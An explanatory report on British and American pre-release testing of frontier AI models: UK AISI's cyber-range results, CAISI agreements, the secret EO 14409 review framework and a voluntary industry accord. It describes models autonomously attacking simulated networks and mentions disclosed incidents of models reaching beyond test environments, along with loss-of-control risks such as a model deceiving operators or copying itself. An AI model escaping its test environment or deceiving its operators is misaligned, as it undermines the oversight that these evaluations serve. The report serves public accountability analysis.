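# Legitimacy and accountability of closed government-industry evaluations of frontier AI

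## AI evaluations and the government bodies that run them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since late 2023, the British and American governments have run technical bodies that test such models, often before the companies that develop them release them to the public. These pre-release evaluations test what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and how well its safeguards hold. The two governments test mostly by agreement with developers rather than under a law that compels it, and outsiders often cannot find out what the testers looked for or found. This raises a question of accountability, or who can make the testers explain their conduct, judge it and impose consequences. It also raises a question of legitimacy, or whether the testers have a right to make decisions that others have reason to accept.

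### One test in detail

"The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network, known as a cyber range, that the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), built to test whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack by itself. UK AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and flaws that experts have arranged so that each break-in opens the way to the next. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must scout the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and other credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, and the score depends on how far the model gets.

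A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to an agent program, which passes each of the model's commands to a computer and returns the output to the model. They also supply Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When the record of earlier work grows too long, the program condenses it so the model can continue.

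UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

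UK AISI concluded from these results only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because its test range has no human defenders or defensive software and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms. A pre-release test of this kind can show that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one. In the first round, for example, Mythos could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems, and the newer version later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Scores were also still rising when the token budget ran out.

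### Four parts of the criteria

The "criteria" of an evaluation have four parts, and a government can publish or withhold each one separately. The *risk tested for* is the harm that worries the testers, which here is a model attacking a company's network without human help. The *method* is the procedure, including the agent program, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The *test items* are the specific problems given to the model, in this case one network with its planted flaws. The *threshold* is the result that triggers an action, such as delaying the release or limiting who may use the model.

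For The Last Ones, UK AISI disclosed the risk, much of the method and an outline of the test item, but no threshold. Its report on Mythos attaches no consequence to any score, which fits the remit ministers gave the institute at its founding. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

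Unlike the other three, a threshold cannot be determined by measurement. Suppose a government decided to hold back for a month any model able to complete The Last Ones. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts. Officials would have to decide whether one success is enough, and whether a success counts if it took 100 million tokens when an ordinary attacker might pay for only ten million. Those are judgements about how much risk to bear and who should bear it. In the United States, officials now make a judgement of this kind in secret. Under Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a classified benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models meet it, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

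### What makes an evaluation closed

An evaluation is closed to the extent that only the government bodies and companies involved know its criteria, results or participants. UK AISI's test of Mythos was largely open, since anyone can read the scores and the testers' doubts about them. The American arrangements of 2026 are much more closed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it.

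Developers also test their own models, and often keep the details private. The British government gave this as one of its reasons for starting its own evaluations. It wrote in 2023 that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. A closed government evaluation solves this problem only for the government. Everyone else still has to rely on results they cannot verify, although these come from people with no product to sell.

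Unlike either of these, an independent evaluator who publishes a test lets other specialists check the method, object to it or try to repeat the work. But independent evaluators lack the secret information that some national security questions depend on, and the British government argued that only governments could run the evaluations that address those questions. Independent evaluators also cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

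A licence differs from all of these in its legal force. Where the law requires one, a company may not sell its product until an authority permits it, and the authority must normally follow published conditions and defend a refusal if the applicant challenges it. Neither government claims such a power over frontier models. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator". A clause in EO 14409, quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A developer that takes part in a closed evaluation therefore receives no permit and, on paper, cannot be refused one, so it has nothing to appeal against if officials show their displeasure by other means.

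### How governments became evaluators

Britain moved first. On 2 November 2023, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced, it turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Ministers gave several reasons besides the secrecy of company tests. Developers followed no common standard of quality, and a government that understood the technology poorly could not make good policy about it. The founding paper set out a broad list of risks to test for:

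- misuse of a model for crime, cyber-attacks or weapons
- harms to society, among them biased outputs and manipulation
- weak safeguards and poor security
- loss of human control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month. President Biden's government placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department that specializes in measurement. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, it disclosed that the British institute had tested the model before release and shared the results with the American institute, MeriTalk later reported. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

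Biden had also used an executive order to require companies to give the government the results of their safety tests. Trump rescinded that requirement as a burden on innovation on his first day back in office in January 2025, CIO Dive noted. The voluntary agreements survived, but the list of risks changed. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and stated that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list, which included bias and discrimination, though the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth,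 maintained that it had focused on security from the start.

The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the federal government and asked it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so the same small office would both evaluate companies' products and represent their interests abroad.

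### The CAISI agreements

NIST has announced the American body's testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Outsiders know only the terms that the government chose to announce. The 2024 terms appear in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and the later ones in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

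| | NIST, August 2024 | NIST, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after public release | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed; testing in classified settings possible |
| Feedback to the company | Suggestions for safety improvements, planned together with the British institute | Information-sharing that leads to "voluntary product improvements" |
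| Other people involved | Joint research with each company | Evaluators from across government, through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Publication of results | No commitment | No commitment |

The government needs developers' goodwill to test models without their safeguards. Publicly sold models usually refuse to help with an attack, so a tester who wants to know what a model could do for a determined criminal needs a version without those refusals, which only the developer can supply. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first two agreements as not legally binding. If that is right, a company unhappy with its evaluators could stop sending them models.

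Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have released the text of any of these agreements. NIST disclosed in May 2026 that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but did not say which terms had changed. Even Congress's own researchers seem to have had little more information. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by quoting a phrase that appears word for word in NIST's press release. It added that the agreements had not provided for public transparency about testing and had not covered every frontier company.

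Findings may be published even when a press release does not mention publication, and some have been. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI had found security problems in both companies' systems, but referred readers to the companies' own blogs for details. Readers therefore learned about the flaws from the companies responsible for them, after the flaws had been fixed. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models, but NIST's announcement named none of the models and gave no results.

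On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had already taken down its page announcing the three new agreements. The link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been instructed to remove the page while the White House worked out its executive order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

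### Why the task moved toward the security agencies

The White House was drafting an order because models like Mythos had arrived. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of its capabilities. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May GPT-5.5 had matched it and Chinese developers were racing to catch up. The administration had scrapped Biden's reporting rule, but Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) noted that it was now considering many of the ideas in the order it had revoked.

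Officials disagreed about who should do the testing. Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* reports that the national cyber director proposed an evaluation centre in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials resisted. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), citing several people familiar with the work, reports that the NSA, which breaks codes and hacks foreign networks for the United States, was already testing Mythos.

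Two considerations favoured the security agencies. First, realistic cyber tests require knowledge of how skilled attackers work and which defences fail. This knowledge is often secret, and a center with a remit for unclassified evaluations was poorly suited to keeping it, though CAISI's May agreements had begun to address this by providing for classified testing. Second, the agencies wanted the models for their own purposes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA "the most capable hacking tools".

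Himes's remark is a good argument for letting the NSA use such models early, but a much weaker one for letting it decide how dangerous they are. Himes himself wanted the Commerce Department to keep a role. Because hacking is part of the NSA's work, the agency has its own interest in a model that is good at it. The NSA is also less used to explaining its methods in public than a measurement laboratory is.

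EO 14409 nonetheless gave the NSA the central role. The order lists NIST among the agencies to consult and does not mention CAISI. Later in June, Senator Budd's office wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

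## How the United States reviews a frontier model before release

Two documents govern the American review. The first, Executive Order 14409, is five pages long and public. The second is a voluntary framework that officials wrote under the order. The White House has withheld it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings in August and described them to reporters.

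### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test that picks out the models worth reviewing and to design a voluntary review procedure. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), through the Director of the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had to consult the president's science adviser, NIST and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy for the White House.

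The secret test is a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of problems on which testers score every model in the same way. The order does not describe the problems or the scoring, so the test could resemble The Last Ones, in which models attack a simulated network, or be quite different. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, no matter how dangerous officials thought it was.

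The order requires officials to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others from the Department of War. Grammatically, that phrase refers to the threshold. In the law-firm summary on Mondaq, it also covers the decision about each model, which is a sensible reading because the order otherwise leaves that decision to "the Federal Government" in general. On both readings, the Director must consult the other officials but can overrule them.

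A developer may never learn how its model performed. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and under its last section, the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

The officials had to design the review procedure together with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect the developer's secrets. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order names no partners, but an earlier section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered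 models.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have exclusive access. A developer that followed the order exactly could therefore take much longer than a month to reach the public, although news reports usually shorten the timing to "30 days before release". Earlier drafts had set the early-access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

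The clause that disclaims licensing applies only to section 3. It does not stop officials from asking a developer to delay a release, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give the agencies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports against two of Anthropic's models.

The order also sets no standard for passing the review. A model that crosses the threshold is covered, but the order does not specify what officials should look for during the 30 days, what finding would justify a delay or how a developer could contest one. The Congressional Research Service pointed out other gaps in July. It was unclear who would do the technical work of building the benchmark, and with what resources. The review could also miss dangers if major developers did not take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if a month was too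 short. Gathering sensitive details of the leading models in federal systems might also create a target for attackers.

### What is known of the framework

On Monday 3 August an official told Axios that the White House's AI framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about the next steps had begun (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official would not describe the contents. Observers had expected to see the details because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, but the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also confirmed that the framework was complete and reported that the White House would meet companies the next day.

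Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, though the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished text with selected companies. These included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and Nvidia, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials would not publish the framework but planned a public event later that month to promote it. Semafor added that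 companies without an invitation might not volunteer because they knew too little about what volunteering would involve.

Most of the known contents come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which drew on several people briefed on the meetings. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) gave further accounts the next day. In the table, "official" means that an unnamed White House official made the statement, and "reported" means that it comes from unnamed sources.

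| Point | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Officials finished the framework on time | Official | Axios, CBS News |
| The White House does not plan to publish it | Reported; an official defended withholding the contents | Axios, Axios |
| A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks | Reported | Axios |
| The framework excludes open models | Reported | Axios, Dahlkamp and colleagues |
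| Officials may add open models later | Reported | Mitchell |
| A high-security environment holds the model, and detailed logs record who uses it | Reported | Axios |
| Officials from several offices carry out the review | Reported | Axios |
| Companies should submit versions close to the final product | Reported, as encouragement | Axios |

Several outlets report that the framework excludes open models, but they may have relied on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

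The reported definition of a covered model also differs from the order's. The order covers models that cross a threshold for cyber capability. According to the sources who spoke to Axios, the framework refers to state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither clearly. This wording may be a loose description of the secret threshold for people without a security clearance, an additional condition, or a broader condition that would bring in biological weapons. Developers cannot measure a model against such vague phrases. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box".

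The exclusion of open models does not come from the order either. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. This is easy to defend, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But that is also a strong reason to test an open model before release, while its developer still has the only copy. The officials may have considered other factors, such as the rapid progress of Chinese developers, which Axios noted had revived the argument over open models. If so, they have not publicly explained how they weighed them.

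It is also unclear whose access the framework restricts. Axios wrote that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30 days. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group suing to obtain the framework, takes this to mean the developer's staff. A company would then have to keep some of its own engineers away from their product for a month. The word could equally mean government employees. That would fit the order better, since it calls for protection against leaks and theft by insiders when a developer hands over its model.

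The order lists many departments, which is consistent with a review by several offices, but the NSA appears to have a leading part. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme. Its deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The order also set up a separate programme that uses frontier models to find flaws in other software. Section 2 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates their scanning so that they do not interfere with one another, checks that the flaws they find are real, and helps decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE but, according to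 Protect Democracy, did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal authority. Companies share information through it under legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had conceded that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". When Protect Democracy filed its brief on 1 September, the Senate had passed an extension to 11 December and the group expected the House to follow. Funding was also uncertain because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027.

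### One model's passage through review

Suppose a fictitious developer, Northfield, has built a closed model called Osprey and wants to give it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public some weeks later. The steps below follow the order and, where it doesn't cover something, the reports about the framework.

The process starts out of public view, with a decision that is Northfield's alone. In December its own tests show that Osprey can break into simulated company networks, and its managers must decide whether to tell the government. The order doesn't require them to. Unless officials have shared the threshold with them, they can only guess whether Osprey is above it. If Northfield wasn't invited to the August briefings, it may not even know what it would be agreeing to. It must also choose when to come forward. Officials reportedly prefer to test a nearly finished version, which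 gives results that apply to the product customers will get but leaves Northfield less time to fix whatever the testers find.

In January the government determines whether Osprey is covered. Northfield does not plan to publish Osprey's weights. If it did, the reported exclusion of open models would end the process here. Testers run the classified benchmark, and the Director of the NSA, on the usual reading of the order, judges the result against the classified threshold. The order provides for government access to covered models, but testers would normally need access to Osprey to find out whether it is covered. The framework may solve this problem, or officials may rely on Northfield's own results at first.

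Northfield might not receive the assessment. The public does not learn the score, or even that the test took place, unless someone reveals them. If the Director decides that Osprey is not covered, Northfield can release it without going further in the process. An outsider could not then distinguish Osprey from a model whose developer never contacted the government.

Suppose instead that Osprey is covered. The government's access can start on 30 January, 30 days before the partners get the model. Officials from several offices examine Osprey in a secure environment that records who uses it. They might repeat the cyber-attacks, test whether users can get around the safeguards, or use Osprey to look for flaws in government software. The order doesn't specify which tests they should run, and no one has published a criterion for judging what they find.

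The officials might also want to use Osprey for their own work. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a developer's model but does not set them out. Those rules matter because on 5 June, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders cannot know whether an agency may use Osprey for its own work during the 30 days or only test it.

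Before 1 March, Northfield and the officials must also agree on the trusted partners. The published criterion is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A company that runs power stations would plainly qualify. Two competing security firms might also qualify, but the order has no rule for choosing between them. If Northfield proposes a British bank and the officials object, nothing in the order settles the disagreement. Axios found it unclear whether even allied governments could qualify. Outsiders learn who the partners are only if Northfield, the government or the partners tell them.

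On 1 March the partners receive Osprey and start looking for weaknesses in their own systems. They may pass what they find to GOLD EAGLE. The government's 30 days are now over, and formally Northfield alone decides when to release the model publicly, on whatever commercial and safety grounds it chooses.

The closest real case suggests that the decision may not be so free. On 26 June, before the framework was complete, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement and a message in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad release.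 The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes the whole arrangement, but on this point it relies on OpenAI's own words.

The public waited at least 12 days for GPT-5.6 because of a request whose criteria nobody had published. If officials made a similar request about Osprey, Northfield could refuse without breaching the order, though it would have Anthropic's experience in June to consider. Outsiders would see the release date but would not know that the government had influenced it unless someone disclosed the request, as OpenAI did.

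### Who runs the process now

Formally, the departments named in the order still run the review, and CAISI's agreements with developers are separate from it. The order does not specify whether a CAISI test could replace any part of the classified process, so Northfield might have to go through both.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later, he announced another body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it and that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super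 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

The task force's main job is to carry out the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) notes that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also agreed at the meeting to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system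 for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

None of these tasks is pre-release testing, and nothing announced about the task force takes that work away from the NSA or the three departments. But many of the same people are involved in both. Bessent runs one of the departments in charge of the framework. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the NSA must consult about the threshold, will help Clayton run the working group on the accord. Michael comes from the department that includes the NSA. These officials could therefore start to steer the pre-release review through the task force without any formal transfer of authority, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

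The text of the framework would help to settle who is responsible for what, but it was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It was therefore unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published any part of it since.

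## Negotiated criteria compared with public rules

A public rule is a binding requirement that an authority adopts through an open procedure and publishes. In the United States, an agency can make one only if a statute gives it the power to do so. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, answers them with reasons and publishes the final text, which a court can review. Negotiated criteria come from an agreement between a government and the companies it will evaluate. The 2026 framework's criteria are negotiated, because EO 14409 directed officials to design the framework "with AI developers".

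### How an American agency makes a rule

Suppose Congress wanted the government to test every frontier model for hacking ability before release. It would have to pass a law giving that power to an agency, say the Commerce Department, because an agency can bind companies only where Congress has authorized it to. The department's staff would then draft a rule. They would probably talk to the developers a good deal, and the law does little to limit such talks. The White House budget office would review the draft if the rule was significant.

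The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs the rest of the process. The department publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the law that authorizes it. Courts also expect the department to disclose the main technical studies it relied on. Anyone, including competitors, academics and foreigners, may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The department must consider the comments and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final text. Because courts expect this statement to answer every significant objection, it is often longer than the rule. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

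Anyone the rule harms can then sue. A court will strike it down if the department lacked authority, skipped a step or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, for example by ignoring an important problem. To change or repeal the rule, the department must repeat these steps. Under such a rule, the fictitious developer Northfield would know before it finished Osprey which models needed a test, which results had consequences and how to contest them.

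In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a public rule for frontier AI that would have made developers report regularly on training runs above 10^26 computing operations and on the results of their safety tests. Anyone could read that threshold and object to it. But the department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, almost 15 months after Biden signed it.

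A public rule can also have secret parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to defend themselves against a "design basis threat", the attackers they must be able to repel. The commission took public comments and issued the description of this threat as a rule in 2007. The published text describes the attackers in general terms, and only people with authorized access get the details. Critics sued because the rule did not require plants to defend against attacks by aircraft, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. A government could therefore keep a benchmark classified and still have a public rule on who must take the test and what follows from the result.

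### Negotiated rules, advice, guidance and deals

American law also has several procedures that give companies a larger part or require less of officials. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets an agency convene a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, to negotiate a draft rule. The agency must announce which interests will be represented and by whom, then allow 30 days for anyone left out to object or apply for a seat. An impartial facilitator chairs the meetings. The committee seeks consensus, which means agreement by every interest unless the members choose another definition. If it succeeds, the agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal and takes public comment as usual, so the negotiation replaces only the agency's private drafting.

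Officials who only want advice can set up an advisory committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires these committees to have a balanced membership and open meetings, although an agency can close a meeting to protect secrets. The Act is easy to avoid because it applies to groups that give collective advice, so it usually does not cover officials who ask ten companies for separate opinions.

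Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. Officials can write it alone or with anyone they choose, and it does not legally bind the public.

Finally, the government can make a deal with one company at a time. *Regulation by Deal* (Davidoff and Zaring, 2009) describes the American response to the 2008 financial crisis in these terms, as a series of hurried contracts with failing firms. Only the parties negotiate a deal, and they mostly decide whether anyone else sees it.

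| Procedure | Who takes part | What officials must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rulemaking | The agency drafts; anyone can comment | Proposal, legal authority, final text and reasons |
| Negotiated rulemaking | A committee of affected interests drafts; anyone can comment | The committee's subject and members, then the same as for an ordinary rule |
| Advisory committee | A balanced group of outsiders, usually in open session | Charter, notices of meetings, minutes and papers, except for secrets |
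| Guidance | Officials and anyone they consult | The text, if it states general policy |
| Individual deal | Officials and one company | Usually nothing under the law on rulemaking |

Governments and companies can negotiate voluntary agreements in public. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with the government for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. In return, officials must announce the meetings at which they develop an agreement, open them to the public unless secrets are at stake, and keep a full transcript. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, and it published the agreement.

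### The legal basis of the 2026 framework

EO 14409, as published in the Federal Register, cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its authority but does not name a statute that authorizes the review. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from its lawsuit to obtain the framework's text, alleges that the government has not specified a statutory basis anywhere else.

The framework may not need an act of Congress, because officials can ask a company for help and the company can agree without one. Officials need only the money for the work and an agency whose job it fits, and protecting the government's most sensitive computer systems is already part of the NSA's job. The order's clause disclaiming licensing supports this argument, because if a developer can refuse without penalty, the framework imposes no duty and officials need no power to impose one. The argument fails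 if developers cannot refuse in practice.

The word "voluntary" also takes the framework out of most of the procedures. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule so broadly that the framework could well count as one. But the Act exempts several kinds of rule from notice and comment, and at least three of these exemptions might apply:

- **Policy statements and internal procedure.** A document that binds nobody and describes how officials intend to run a review fits here most easily.
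- **Military and foreign affairs.** This could cover the NSA's part, since the agency belongs to the Department of War. It is a worse fit for the Treasury's part, or for the choice of which banks and hospitals get a model early.
- **Contracts.** The government's agreements with individual developers might qualify.

These exemptions excuse officials from inviting comments but not from publishing the result. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, separately requires agencies to publish the general policies they adopt. It exempts properly classified material, but an official has acknowledged that the framework is unclassified, and Protect Democracy is not asking for the benchmark or its thresholds. The agencies might still argue that the framework is not a general policy or that another exception covers it, but that defence is narrower than the one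 they have against holding a comment period.

The framework itself would be difficult to challenge in court. Courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and the plaintiff must show harm. A developer that joined voluntarily would struggle to meet either requirement. A developer that was left out would have to show how it was harmed by a text it has never read. Protect Democracy makes a similar point in its complaint: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

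Unlike the voluntary framework, the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June bind companies and rest on a statute. But that statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts the controls from notice and comment and from most court review. Officials can therefore impose binding controls on frontier models with almost as little public procedure as under the voluntary framework.

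The framework most resembles a set of individual deals written up as guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, as members of a negotiated rulemaking committee would. But the White House does not appear to have published a list of the interests represented, invited anyone else to apply to join, or taken public comments on the result. Whether the discussions should have followed the rules for advisory committees depends on whether officials asked the companies for joint or separate advice, which nobody outside the discussions seems to know.

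### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a different kind of agreement because its text is public. Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social media platform, the day he signed it. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. AFP counted fewer than 400 words and four substantive points in the text (*What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

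Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Stan also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed the accord and then drafted it. If so, one of the companies that would have to follow the standards wrote them.

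The fullest account of the terms comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
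2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The concern about hacking was timely because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had previously committed to them.

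The accord names risks to test for, which is only the first of the four parts of evaluation criteria. Its four layers do not include the other three: a test method, test items and a threshold at which a company must hold a model back.

Under the accord, each company checks itself, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, and the companies act together only in regular meetings. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, compared it to "grading each other's homework". Trump also called it "self-policing", which is more accurate than "policing each other" or Musk's comparison because no company inspects another.

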